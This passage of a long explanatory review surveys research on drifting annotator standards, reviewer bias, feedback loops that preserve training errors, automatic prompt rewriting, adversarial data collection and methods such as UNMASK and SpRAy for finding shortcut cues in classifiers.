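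The voters became stricter, whereas the two EvalGen participants relaxed their rule. Chen and colleagues suggest that voters came to expect more as AI in general improved. In 2024, when most of the voting took place, the stronger of two models received a steady share of the votes that picked a winner, so voters had not become less likely to prefer it.

This matters for a classifier because "hateful" and "not hateful" are absolute judgements, like "both are bad". If a team's standard changes over several months, the classifier's measured accuracy can change even if the classifier doesn't. Chatbot answers are very different from forum posts, so the size of the drift doesn't apply here, but the correction could. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change in strictness from votes on other models that hadn't changed, and used it to correct each model's trend. This cut the average trend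 from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) evaluates a system that generates research ideas. People rated ideas in two waves, and researchers used changes in the ratings of a control idea to measure how much the raters' standards had shifted. Without this check, they could have mistaken a shift in standards for an improvement in the system, or missed a real improvement. A labelling team could do the same by rating a fixed set of posts again in each round.

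### Correcting the model's explanations

Reviewers can also correct the reasons behind a classifier's answers. In explanation-based correction, the model marks the part of an image or text that it relied on, and a person says when it should have used something else. The method depends on good feedback, and earlier research had suggested that the order in which people see the model's mistakes might affect the feedback they give.

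*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs of faces with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it to the right place. The classifier didn't exist, so the researchers could decide exactly when it seemed to make mistakes.

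In the first experiment, 359 people each reviewed 40 images with boxes marking faces, and 60% of the boxes were right. One group saw most of the mistakes in the first half, another saw most of them in the second half, and a third saw them spread evenly. Accuracy, measured as how much of the face a participant's final box covered, was 75 to 76% in all three groups.

The order in which people saw the model's mistakes had only a small effect. On difficult images where the model's box was wrong, people who had seen most of the mistakes early submitted boxes that overlapped the model's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other groups. Seeing mistakes early seems to have made people trust the model slightly less.

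In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that their feedback had updated the model in between. The boxes in the first session were right 40, 60 or 80% of the time, depending on the group, and the second session was the same for everyone. Accuracy in the second session was 78% in every group, and agreement with the model was similar across groups. The researchers conclude that order effects are not a significant obstacle to explanation-based correction.

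The evidence for that conclusion is good, at least for simple visual tasks. But finding a face is easier than judging whether a classifier should have relied on a group's name, because participants knew what a face was and even blurred images had a definite right answer. Judging the use of a name is especially hard when the post is hateful and the name is part of the insult. In the first experiment, participants covered 80% of the face on average when the model's box was right and 69% when it was wrong. That gap may show some anchoring, but moving a box accurately in six seconds is also harder than confirming one.

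In another study, *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), correcting a model's explanations did not teach people when to trust it. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a classifier that was right in 80% of cases. Three of the four groups practised on eight reviews in which they could correct the classifier's word highlights and then got feedback. Average accuracy in those groups fell from 67% before the practice to 63% afterwards. The order of the practice reviews made no significant difference.

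The participants had begun to rely on the classifier less, although it was better at the task than they were. They also underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that it was right on about 58% of the reviews. Reviewers can therefore make a classifier worse by rejecting correct labels as well as by accepting wrong ones.

The design of the practice task may partly explain the result. Participants had to judge how strongly single words suggested a fake review, and the researchers decided which highlights were right. In one example, a participant marked the word "the" as deceptive, and the feedback corrected this to somewhat deceptive. Few people could learn much about a classifier from such feedback. The researchers also did not retrain the classifier, so the experiment tested the effect of corrections on the reviewer but not on the model.

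### The missing test

These experiments provide good evidence that suggestions can change reviewers' labels, and that a model can score better against those labels than against independent ones. They also show that people correct many mistakes, particularly obvious ones. The evidence that several rounds of revision fail to improve a prompt is weaker, because it comes from 20 people and one subjective task.

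None of the experiments measured whether a classifier relied on a specific cue, or whether review changed how much it did. Even where reviewers followed a model closely, its errors may have had many causes. To test for a shortcut, researchers would have to choose a cue in advance, include counterexamples among the items for review, and compare how often people accept errors caused by the cue with how often they accept other errors. They would then have to retrain the classifier or revise its prompt with the reviewers' labels, and test it on items where the cue doesn't predict the correct label.

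## Experiments that repeat the training cycle

No study appears to have run the whole development loop with people and measured in each round how much the classifier relied on a known cue. *Clarify* (2024) covers part of the loop: after a first round of training, non-experts describe a misleading correlation that the model has learned, and the system uses their description to correct the model. Because the model learned the shortcut before people reviewed it, the study can't show whether repeated review would have created the shortcut.

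Most experiments that repeat the training cycle replace the person with a fixed procedure or another language model, so they show what can happen when no person intervenes.

### How training can settle on the wrong answer

Developers often stop when the results stop changing. *Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proves that stable results can be wrong.

Let θ stand for a model's settings and L(θ) for its true error, which is lowest at the right settings. The slope of the error, ∇L, shows which way is uphill, and training takes repeated steps downhill. Now suppose that something in the training signal, such as consistently wrong labels, adds a push b to every step:

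new θ = old θ − η × (∇L(old θ) + b)

Here η is the step size. The model stops changing where the slope and the push cancel out, at ∇L = −b. The slope is zero at the right settings, so if b isn't zero, the model must settle somewhere else.

For example, if a model has a single setting θ and its error is (θ − 3)²/2, the right value is 3. With b = −1 and η = 0.5, a model that starts at 0 moves to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and approaches 4. It reaches the right value on its second step and then moves past it. Each step is half as long as the one before, so someone who watched only the size of the changes would think the training had gone well.

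The proof assumes that the error has a single lowest point, like a bowl, that the steps are small enough, and that the push settles at a constant nonzero value. The error in large networks doesn't have such a simple shape, and Zhang and colleagues claim only that this kind of failure can exist. The proof also takes the push as given, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer's corrections would add to it or cancel it.

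### A constructed shortcut in chest X-rays

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with 433 real chest X-rays. About half are from patients with an enlarged heart, and the rest are normal. In the training and validation images, every X-ray of an enlarged heart was taken from front to back, and every normal one was taken from back to front.

A network trained on these images classified 97.9% of the validation images correctly. It got 98.2% right on test images with the same pairing of diagnosis and direction, but only 39.6% on images with the opposite pairing. A network that used only the direction would have got every image with the opposite pairing wrong, so this one must have used other information too.

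All the diagnoses were correct, and the training looked normal. But the researchers created the perfect correlation by choosing the images, and they trained the network once rather than in rounds. They present the example only as motivation. Like the audits of finished classifiers, it doesn't test the development loop.

### Models that change their own labels

To study feedback, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network first made 30 passes through the correctly labelled pictures. During the next 10 to 50 passes, a program changed car labels with a probability of 50%. The new label was the class other than car to which the network assigned the highest probability, so if the network had misclassified the car, the label became the class it had predicted.

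Afterwards, the network recognised on average 23% to 50% of the cars in the test pictures, depending on the number of passes. The loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, rose briefly and then fell. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 19 to 33 percentage points, and more passes didn't consistently lower accuracy.

The researchers also tried two other ways of changing labels. The ranges in the table cover the average results for 10, 20, 30 and 50 passes.

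| Change to the labels | Accuracy on cars afterwards |
|---|---|
| Car labels changed at random, with a probability of 50% | 92–94% |
| Car labels changed according to the network's predictions, with a probability of 50% | 23–50% |
| After each pass, the network's own labels for the 7.5% of all pictures it found hardest to decide | 91–94% |

Random changes did little harm, presumably because they scattered the wrong labels over many classes and "car" remained the most common label. The feedback program concentrated the wrong labels on the class that the network already tended to confuse with cars. The wrong labels that reviewers accept from a model are likewise the model's own mistakes. But the program was far worse than a careless reviewer, because it was designed to turn correct labels into wrong ones.

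In the last row of the table, the network relabelled about 70% of the training pictures over 50 passes and still recognised 92% of the cars. Most of its new labels were presumably right, because it had already learned the task well. Repeatedly letting a model relabel its training data doesn't have to lower accuracy, at least when the model starts out accurate.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to a development loop, because the model's answers could also restore correct labels. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, on school mathematics problems. For questions containing words such as "percent" or "ratio", they replaced the correct answers with numbers 25% too high. After 200 training steps, and every 500 steps after that, the model answered all 1,164 of these questions again. A program then chose the labels for a random fifth of them for the next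 round of training. It used the correct answer if the model's answer was near it, and the false answer if the model's answer was near that instead.

Accuracy on new questions of this type fell from 67.1% to 31.0% in the first 200 steps, and to 13.4% after 1,700 steps. The loss fell throughout, and accuracy on other questions stayed above 70%. When the researchers trained the model on the false answers throughout, without feedback, accuracy fell to 11.3% after 1,000 steps and about 6% later. The feedback therefore didn't make the error worse than fixed false answers did, but it didn't correct the error either, and the model mostly confirmed the false answers once it had learned them.

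This is good evidence that a loop can preserve a consistent error from its first round. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because the researchers supplied wrong answers, and a shortcut can develop even when the answers are correct. The experiment also lacked a reviewer, who might have noticed that the answers were all 25% too high.

### Removing a shortcut with counterexamples

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave a network a shortcut and then tried to remove it. They marked every car picture in the CIFAR-10 training data with a faint 4-by-4-pixel patch in one corner. To measure how much the network relied on the patch, they added it to 9,000 test pictures of other things and calculated the share for which the network's answer changed. This share, the sensitivity to the patch, was 0.335, up from 0.012 before training on the marked pictures. The network also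 recognised only 48.3% of cars without the patch, presumably because it had come to rely on the patch to identify them.

They then continued training the networks on a few extra pictures. About half were correctly labeled pictures of other objects with the patch, and the rest were pictures of cars without it. A control group of networks received the same pictures and labels, but without the patch on the other objects.

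| Extra pictures | Fall in sensitivity with the patch on other objects | Fall in sensitivity without the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 |

With 50 extra pictures that included the patch, sensitivity fell to about 0.101 and accuracy on cars rose to 80.5%. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the unmarked cars, which the control group also received. The control is the most useful part of the experiment because it separates the effect of the counterexamples from the effect of further training. Only adding more pictures with the patch brought further improvement. The same extra training did no evident harm to networks that had never learned the shortcut.

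The result doesn't show that a team could find and correct a shortcut it didn't know about. The researchers had added the patch themselves, could produce as many counterexamples as they liked, and had chosen a patch strength that produced a strong shortcut in trial runs. Zhang and colleagues say that they offer no general method for discovering unknown errors.

They found a similar pattern in a program that searched an artificial landscape for the best region, using its own predictions to decide where to look next. After 332 observations, it favored a broad, fairly good region over a narrower, better one. The researchers selected 19 runs with this error and added new observations. Adding ten accurate observations at random places never corrected the error, but adding one near the better region corrected it in 13 runs, and adding five there corrected it in all 19.

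### Patching rules to fit corrected items

In many development loops, a correction changes a written rule instead of a neural network. Li, Gilad and colleagues (2025) automate this step with RuleCleaner, described in *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data*. RuleCleaner starts with simple rules, such as labelling a product review positive if it contains "star" or "stars", and repairs them to better fit a few texts with known labels. Another program combines the votes of many such rules into one label for each text.

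RuleCleaner first looks for the fewest vote changes that would give each known text enough votes and enough correct votes, while keeping each rule sufficiently accurate. It then adds conditions to the rules to produce those changes. In the paper's example, the rule about stars was wrong about two reviews that began "one star", so RuleCleaner added the condition that a review containing both "star" and "one" is negative.

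Li and colleagues consider this repair sensible, and it probably is for most reviews, but the new rule would also label "five stars, one of my best purchases" as negative. Another repair in the same example looks less sensible. The original rule treated the word "money" as a sign of a negative review, so it mislabeled a review that began "yes, get it!" and praised a pool as money well spent. The repaired rule labels a review positive if it contains both "money" and "yes". The word "yes" separates this review from the others in the sample, but it is weak evidence of whether a customer liked the product.

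RuleCleaner can almost always find word conditions that fit the corrections. The preliminary version of *Refining Labeling Functions With Limited Labeled Data* (2025) points out that such conditions can fit any set of corrections as long as any two texts differ in at least one word. Fitting the corrected items is therefore no evidence that a rule expresses the intended concept. RuleCleaner reduces the risk of learning an unintended rule by changing few votes and tolerating some errors.

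According to the preliminary version, the repairs raised accuracy on eight of nine datasets, using at most 150 known labels. Although patching can add misleading cues, it also removed one from a rule that a language model had written. The rule treated text messages containing words such as "call" as legitimate, even though "call" is common in spam.

The choice of known texts probably helped, because the researchers made sure that the combined rules had mislabelled half of them. A team can do this only if it has a larger labelled set to choose from. The researchers also measured accuracy on the same collections that supplied the corrections, so a repaired rule could become more accurate by relying on a cue. One of the collections they list has 44,898 real and fake news articles, the same number as the collection Verma audited, where the publishers' house style was enough to predict the label.

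### Prompts that language models rewrite

Language models can also revise a classifier's instructions without a person. In a method called textual gradients, a model answers questions using the current prompt. A language model then explains how the answers should have been better, proposes changes to the prompt and rewrites it. This feedback guides the changes much as a gradient, or slope, guides ordinary training.

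In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether textual feedback works like a gradient by giving the optimization method wrong answers to learn from. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, on expert-level science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with made-up operations. If the feedback worked like a gradient, wrong answers should have made the prompts much worse.

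They found no significant drop in accuracy for any of the three. The evidence against a large drop is fairly good for the basic method, which they ran 30 times under each condition, giving them about a 79% chance of detecting one. The evidence is weak for a version that tests several rewritten prompts on separate questions and keeps the best. They ran that version only five times, which gave them a 12% chance of detecting a large drop.

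Even after 100 rounds, the prompts didn't lead the model to reproduce the wrong answers. For the science questions, one sentence in the prompt could have described the pattern, because the answer labeled correct was always the option after the real one. Melcer and colleagues think the prompts mostly encouraged general habits, such as reasoning step by step and answering concisely. This suggests that a few wrong labels may do little damage to a prompt, but also that a higher score is poor evidence that the prompt captures the distinction behind the labels.

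### A false rule that raised the score

Melcer and colleagues also traced the origin of the most important rule in one very successful prompt. The logic puzzles ask whether each of three people is telling the truth. The correct answer is occasionally "unknown", but the model gave that answer too often.

In this run, a second language model criticised the answers without access to the correct ones. Its feedback on one puzzle included the claim that the puzzle had a definite answer for all three people, although one person's answer was unknown. The next piece of feedback generalised this mistake, and the rewritten prompt included a rule that such puzzles always have definite answers.

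The rule was false but raised accuracy on new puzzles, because "unknown" was usually wrong. The researchers confirmed that the rule mattered by testing the prompt with and without each of its eight sections. When the feedback used the correct answers, the method usually produced a milder and more accurate rule, such as trying several approaches before answering "unknown". Prompts with the milder rule scored lower, because the model still often gave up early.

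Among these experiments, this one comes closest to a loop that writes a shortcut into a codebook. The rule works only when few answers are unknown, so it scores well on a held-out test but would do poorly on a test in which "unknown" was often correct. No person reviewed the rule. Someone who knew the puzzles well would probably have rejected it, but a team that compared only the scores would have kept it.

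### Long prompts and narrow rules

Rewritten prompts can also fill up with rules that help only with a few examples. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, illustrate this with a task of counting objects. A broad rule is to list every item before giving the total. A narrow rule is to count tomatoes as vegetables instead of fruits, which is useless unless a question mentions tomatoes. They define the inefficiency of a prompt as

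inefficiency = length × (1 − average scope)

Length is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. A rule's scope, which runs from 0 to 1, measures its average relevance to the inputs the prompt should handle. A 100-token prompt with an average scope of 0.9 would have an inefficiency of 10, while a 400-token prompt with an average scope of 0.5 would have an inefficiency of 200.

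The TextReg method never calculates this number, because nobody can measure scope directly. Instead, it counts the prompt's tokens and uses a language model to judge whether the latest rewrite narrowed the rules. It also discards feedback that applies only to particular examples and gives more weight to corrections that recur. If a prompt has grown or narrowed too much, TextReg asks for a shorter or more general version.

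Fu and colleagues developed prompts on puzzles with three objects and on one set of school mathematics problems. They then tested them on puzzles with five or seven objects and on two other sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy over these six tests for four small open models. TextGrad is an established textual-gradient method, and the fixed prompt is an instruction to reason step by step.

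| Model | Fixed prompt | TextGrad | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 59.9% | 59.1% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.5% | 71.2% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.7% | 57.5% | 64.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 78.9% | 72.7% | 80.4% |

TextGrad's prompts did worse than the fixed prompt in 14 of the 24 comparisons, so repeated rewriting often made a prompt less useful for slightly different questions. TextReg's prompts did better than TextGrad's in 23 of the 24, by up to 11.8 percentage points. Some of this gain only made up for what TextGrad had lost, and on Phi-3.5-Mini the fixed prompt was still the best for both sets of mathematics problems.

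These results are compatible with those of Melcer and colleagues, who saw no overfitting after 100 rounds. They tested their prompts on new questions of the same kind, whereas Fu and colleagues changed the questions. The two teams also used different models.

A prompt that avoids narrow rules can still contain shortcuts. The false rule about "unknown" is short and applies to every logic puzzle, so a preference for short prompts with broad rules wouldn't remove it. The main tests of TextReg involved reasoning and arithmetic, so they don't show how it would affect a codebook for hate speech.

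### Irrelevant prompts that raise scores

A prompt can raise a score even when its content has nothing to do with the task. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, had a language model write prompts about unrelated personas, rituals and styles. A filter rejected any prompt with words related to the task. The researchers tested 24 prompts, had the model write variations on the best five, and repeated this for three rounds.

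On Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the four models tested, the irrelevant prompts averaged 73.2% accuracy over seven benchmarks. PromptWizard, a method that tailors prompts to the task, averaged 68.0%, and the best standard prompt averaged 60.1%. The irrelevant prompts also beat PromptWizard on two of the smaller models and came within half a percentage point of it on the third. But on the two smallest models, a standard prompt did slightly better than both the irrelevant prompts and PromptWizard.

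The researchers also tried prompts that were mostly gibberish, with just enough English to specify the answer format. On a set of difficult science questions, these raised the largest model's accuracy to 55.2%, compared with 41.1% for the best standard prompt. This suggests that much of the gain came from the format instructions or some other change in how the model answered.

Most of the prompts worked only for the task and model they came from. On school mathematics problems, the model OLMo-3-7B scored 89.7% with a prompt selected on other problems from the same set and 14.2% with a prompt selected on medical questions.

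A higher score after adding a rule is therefore not enough to show that the rule's content helped. The one-round evaluation of Co-DETECT, for instance, did not include irrelevant rules of similar length and form as a control. However, the irrelevant prompts were the best-scoring of dozens of candidates, so an irrelevant rule picked at random might have no effect.

### People who write examples to fool a model

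In another kind of loop, called adversarial data collection, crowd workers write examples, see the model's answers immediately and earn a bonus for each example that fools it. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested one round of this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). They had workers write questions about Wikipedia passages, randomly assigning them either to try to fool a model or to write without one. They then trained several models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

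Training on the adversarial questions usually helped with other adversarial questions, but it led to worse results on a varied collection of 12 other question sets. A single round of looking for errors may therefore fix the weaknesses the workers happened to find without improving the model in general.

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of data collection. Workers read one of ten passages and wrote sentences that either followed from it or didn't. One group tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third worked without a model. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round.

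Other workers then labelled every sentence without seeing the writer's label. The researchers kept a sentence if the first three labels agreed, or if four of five agreed after two more people labelled it. For the final test, researchers wrote 1,000 new examples about the same passages, without using a model to choose them, and removed 21 they found ambiguous.

For the first four rounds, the sentences written without a model produced the most accurate classifier. After 20 rounds, the classifier trained on sentences written to fool the changing model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on sentences written without a model. It also did better than the one trained on sentences written to fool the unchanging model. It had fewer training examples, because more of the adversarial sentences had failed the label check. Wallace and colleagues argue that each round reveals different weaknesses,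 so many rounds cover more of the task.

The adversarial sentences also contained fewer of the giveaway patterns that audits had found in language inference datasets such as SNLI. This study comes closest to running a full loop with people while also tracking cues. But it tracked cues in the examples and didn't directly measure how much the classifier relied on them. The test used the same ten passages as the training, so it doesn't show how well the benefit carries over to new texts. Both studies used models much weaker than today's, and people may find a current language model harder to fool.

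### Why some loops corrected errors and others kept them

The source of the labels explains part of the difference. Wallace and colleagues had people label each sentence without seeing its original label, so a model's mistake could not automatically become the correct label. In the mathematics experiment, the model's own answers helped determine what it learned next. In the logic puzzles, the feedback came from a critic that was itself wrong.

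Correct labels were not enough, however, because the new items also had to contradict the error. Ten accurate observations in random places did not change the search program's preference, and correctly labelled pictures without the patch reduced the image classifier's shortcut only a little. The workers in the 20-round study had a financial reason to look for items that contradicted the error, and each retraining gave them new weaknesses to find. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the people who revised prompts had no independent labels to check their progress, and nobody selected tweets to expose the model's mistakes.

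This explanation comes mostly from comparing experiments with different tasks and models. The best direct evidence comes from the two sets of pictures that differed only in whether they had the patch, but that comparison tests just the need for counterexamples. No experiment varied both the source of the labels and the choice of items within the same loop.

A random sample of 300 forum posts would include only about six counterexamples, however carefully an independent colleague labelled the posts. The cue-breaking test described earlier contains only counterexamples, but the political scientist could build it only if she already suspected that the classifier relied on the name.

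## Ways to find a shortcut and how well they work

If the political scientist suspects that her classifier relies on the minority's name, she can test for it directly. Finding a cue she hasn't thought of is harder. A language model can propose candidates, or she can look at which parts of the posts influenced the classifier and try to spot something odd.

### Testing a suspected cue

A cue-breaking test can use edited items. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a cue to images that a classifier had not assigned to the class associated with that cue, then calculated the share that the classifier moved into that class. They considered a model faulty if the share was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1. On the forum, the political scientist could add the minority's name to 100 harmless posts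 that the classifier had not flagged, without making them hateful, and count how many it now flags.

The test can also use new items in which the cue and the label are unrelated. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to judge whether a small red square was dark or bright. In 98% of the pictures, the brightness of the background indicated the answer. The network was right on 97.5% of validation pictures with the same imbalance. On test pictures where every combination of square and background was equally common, it was right on only 51.1%, about the same as guessing.

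A lower score on items without the cue doesn't always mean the classifier learned a shortcut, because those items may be harder. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) controlled for this in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound. A second sound accompanied every clip of the target sound in one version of the data (laughter with applause, for example) and none in the other. The table gives recall, averaged over the target sound and all other sounds.

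| Target sound (cue) | Trained with cue, tested with it | Trained with cue, tested without it | Trained without cue, tested with it | Trained without cue, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause (laughter) | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Bird (wind) | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car (male speech) | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| Liquid (female speech) | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
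| Dog (clock) | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |

The liquid classifier trained with speech scored 0.27 lower on clips without speech. The one trained without speech did equally well on clips with and without it, so the two sets were about equally hard and the shortcut probably explains the whole drop. The bird result is less clear because the windy clips may have been easier. The classifier trained with wind scored 0.18 lower on clips without wind, but the one trained without wind also scored 0.08 higher on the windy clips. Each test had only about 50 clips per class, and the margins of error are around 0.06.

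Bolaños and colleagues concluded that four of the five classifiers had learned the shortcut. The dog classifier apparently did not use the clock, although every dog in its training data appeared with one.

### UNMASK, step by step

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues in text classifiers. Its main example is MultiNLI, a language inference dataset in which the crowd workers' wording revealed many of the labels.

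GPT-4o reads 5,000 sentence pairs without their labels, in batches of 40, and proposes surface patterns that may be unrelated to the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. For example, one line tests whether the second sentence is more than 1.5 times as long as the first. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the pattern's description, and GPT-4o rewrites any code that doesn't. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns for MultiNLI, and 172 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates.

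A program then runs every pattern on every pair and compares the results with the labels. It uses Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often an association at least as strong would arise by chance. Testing 172 patterns against three labels takes 516 tests, and about 26 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the program applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold to limit the expected share of false discoveries. Patterns must also pass on the 30% of the data that the program held out. The program keeps the ten best patterns, judged by the strength of the association, how many items with the label have the pattern, and how often the pattern predicts the label correctly.

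The steps so far examine only the data. To test a classifier, the procedure first checks its predictions on counterexamples, which are pairs that contain the pattern but don't have the label associated with it. If the classifier gives them that label unusually often, GPT-4o edits some of the pairs that contain the pattern. Each edit must remove the pattern without changing the correct label. A program checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without being shown its intended label.

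The procedure then compares the classifier's predictions before and after the edit. It confirms a pattern if the probability of the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. One full run on MultiNLI cost about $9.54 in language model fees.

### Why a correlation doesn't prove a shortcut

The paper's opening example is the word "never", which it links to contradictions in MultiNLI with an odds ratio of 2.86. An odds ratio compares the odds of a label with and without a pattern. The detailed results give this figure for a broader pattern, which checks the second sentence for any of 21 negation words, including "never". About 53% of pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with about 28% of the others:

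odds ratio = (0.53 / 0.47) / (0.28 / 0.72) ≈ 2.9

This number is the same for any classifier trained on the data, so it can't show whether a classifier uses the words. The edits showed that both BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, used them. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed the negation words, the predicted probability of a contradiction fell by 7.9 points on average.

The strongest correlation in the list was a pattern that combined "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence with "never", "none" or "no" in the second. Its odds ratio was 10.01, but the test didn't confirm it for either classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it.

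That conclusion is right, but this example is weak evidence for it. Only 27 distinct pairs had usable edits, and the estimated fall was 7.4 points, almost as large as the fall for the negation words. With so few pairs, the test had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall that large, so the classifiers may well use the pattern.

The differences between the classifiers are better evidence. The test confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The three patterns that only BERT used all involved absolute or negative words associated with contradictions. The classifiers had the same training data, so this difference could not have been found from the correlations alone. Both classifiers relied most on the number of words the two sentences shared, and removing that overlap lowered the probability of the associated label by 11 to 15 points.

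### Reliance isn't always a mistake

On two collections of film reviews, the procedure had enough examples to test 13 patterns and confirmed none of them for BERT. They were mostly lists of words such as "superb" and "terrible", and the patterns found in each collection had an average odds ratio of about 5. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result, since such words correlate with the label by expressing the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. BERT could apparently still recognise the opinion from the rest of the review.

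But the test can also confirm patterns that belong to the intended concept. On CivilComments, the procedure confirmed all ten of its patterns as shortcuts to the label "toxic". The one with the largest effect, 67 points for BERT, was a list of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are surely part of what makes a comment toxic, so a person still has to decide which confirmed patterns are unintended.

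Six of the other patterns were lists of group names, such as "muslim" and "black", which makes this the closest real parallel to the forum example. Removing them lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 percentage points. This probably overstates the names' effect, because the edits also removed other confirmed patterns from the same comment. When GPT-4o removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still passed for BERT. The dataset's creators had annotated mentions of eight groups. The patterns, which were found without those annotations, covered all of the groups except "male" and "female".

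### Can language models judge the edits?

If an edit changes the correct label, a classifier that rightly changes its answer will look in this test as if it relies on a cue. Checking GPT-4o's edits with a different model reduces the risk of missing its mistakes, but both models could make the same mistake.

A graduate-level reviewer examined 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label. All but one of the failures were in language inference, where 5 of 50 edits softened the meaning, for example by changing "never" to "rarely".

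That error rate matters because many of the measured effects are small. If 10% of the edits turned a contradiction into something milder, and a classifier correctly lowered the probability of contradiction by 80 points on those, the average would fall by 8 points, which is about the whole effect of the negation words. The real errors were subtle, so they probably caused smaller changes. RoBERTa was also tested on the same edits as BERT, and some of them hardly changed its predictions. Still, the smaller effects are less certain than their p-values indicate. The effects of 40 points or more on CivilComments are much too large for editing errors to explain.

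### Whether the patterns helped to correct the classifier

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns to retrain the classifiers. On CivilComments, they retrained the last layer on groups balanced by pattern and label. BERT's accuracy on the group of comments it handled worst rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that used group labels assigned by hand. Automatically found patterns can apparently replace hand-assigned labels, at least on this dataset.

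They also compared UNMASK with simpler searches, using the same retraining method. Patterns based on single words that correlated with a label led to 64.8%, and adding UNMASK's statistical checks raised this to 68.2%. GPT-4o's proposals without those checks led to 65.1%. With another retraining method, however, the single words did better than UNMASK's patterns, by 69.3% to 66.0%.

For language inference, the main check was HANS, a test set designed so that word overlap between two sentences doesn't predict whether one follows from the other. "The lawyer saw the judge" doesn't follow from "The judge saw the lawyer", although the words are the same. BERT scored 52.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the best retraining method raised this to 65.0%. RoBERTa improved from 74.5% to 78.6%.

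These results show the patterns are useful but don't prove that UNMASK can find unknown cues. Researchers had described the main MultiNLI cues years earlier, and GPT-4o may have learned about them from those papers. The unannotated patterns in CivilComments, such as frequent use of "you", are better evidence that UNMASK can find unknown cues.

The paper also applies the search to RewardBench 2, a benchmark of people's preferences between answers. In the part that tests whether an answer stays on topic, answers longer than 300 words were much more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 6.39). In the mathematics part, answers with a phrase offering to help solve the problem step by step were much more likely to be preferred (odds ratio 22.7).

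This test did not involve a reward model, so it shows which cues a reward model could learn but not whether any model uses them. Some of the patterns may also be legitimate. The strongest, with an odds ratio of 161, was refusing a request that involved personal information, which may be what a safety benchmark should reward.

### What heatmaps compute

Relevance heatmaps don't require a list of candidate cues. In layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the discovery of the horse pictures' copyright tag, a program starts with the network's output score and works backwards. It divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

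relevance of neuron i = sum over j of (z_ij / total input to j) × relevance of neuron j

Here z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1, the neurons that sent them get relevances of 4 and 2. The program repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, whose relevances add up to the original score.

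One heatmap explains one decision, and the cue may be missing from that item. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) therefore compares the heatmaps of many items. It measures how similar they are, with a formula such as

similarity = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

where σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. It then uses these similarities to represent each heatmap by a few numbers and groups the heatmaps into clusters. Ideally, each cluster corresponds to one way in which the classifier reaches its decisions. The program doesn't name the clusters or mark any of them as wrong, so a person must look at the pictures and recognise what they have in common.

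Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on five image datasets with known cues. In most of them, only 10 of 1,000 pictures belonged to each rare combination of cue and label. SpRAy separated the pictures almost perfectly when the cue was the brightness of the background. When the cue was the boldness of a watermark on a face, only 20% of the 30 pictures it assigned to one rare group belonged there. When gender was the cue for blond hair, they obtained no usable groups.

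Even the successful attempts took a lot of human work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on plots of the data, after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have gotten the same results.

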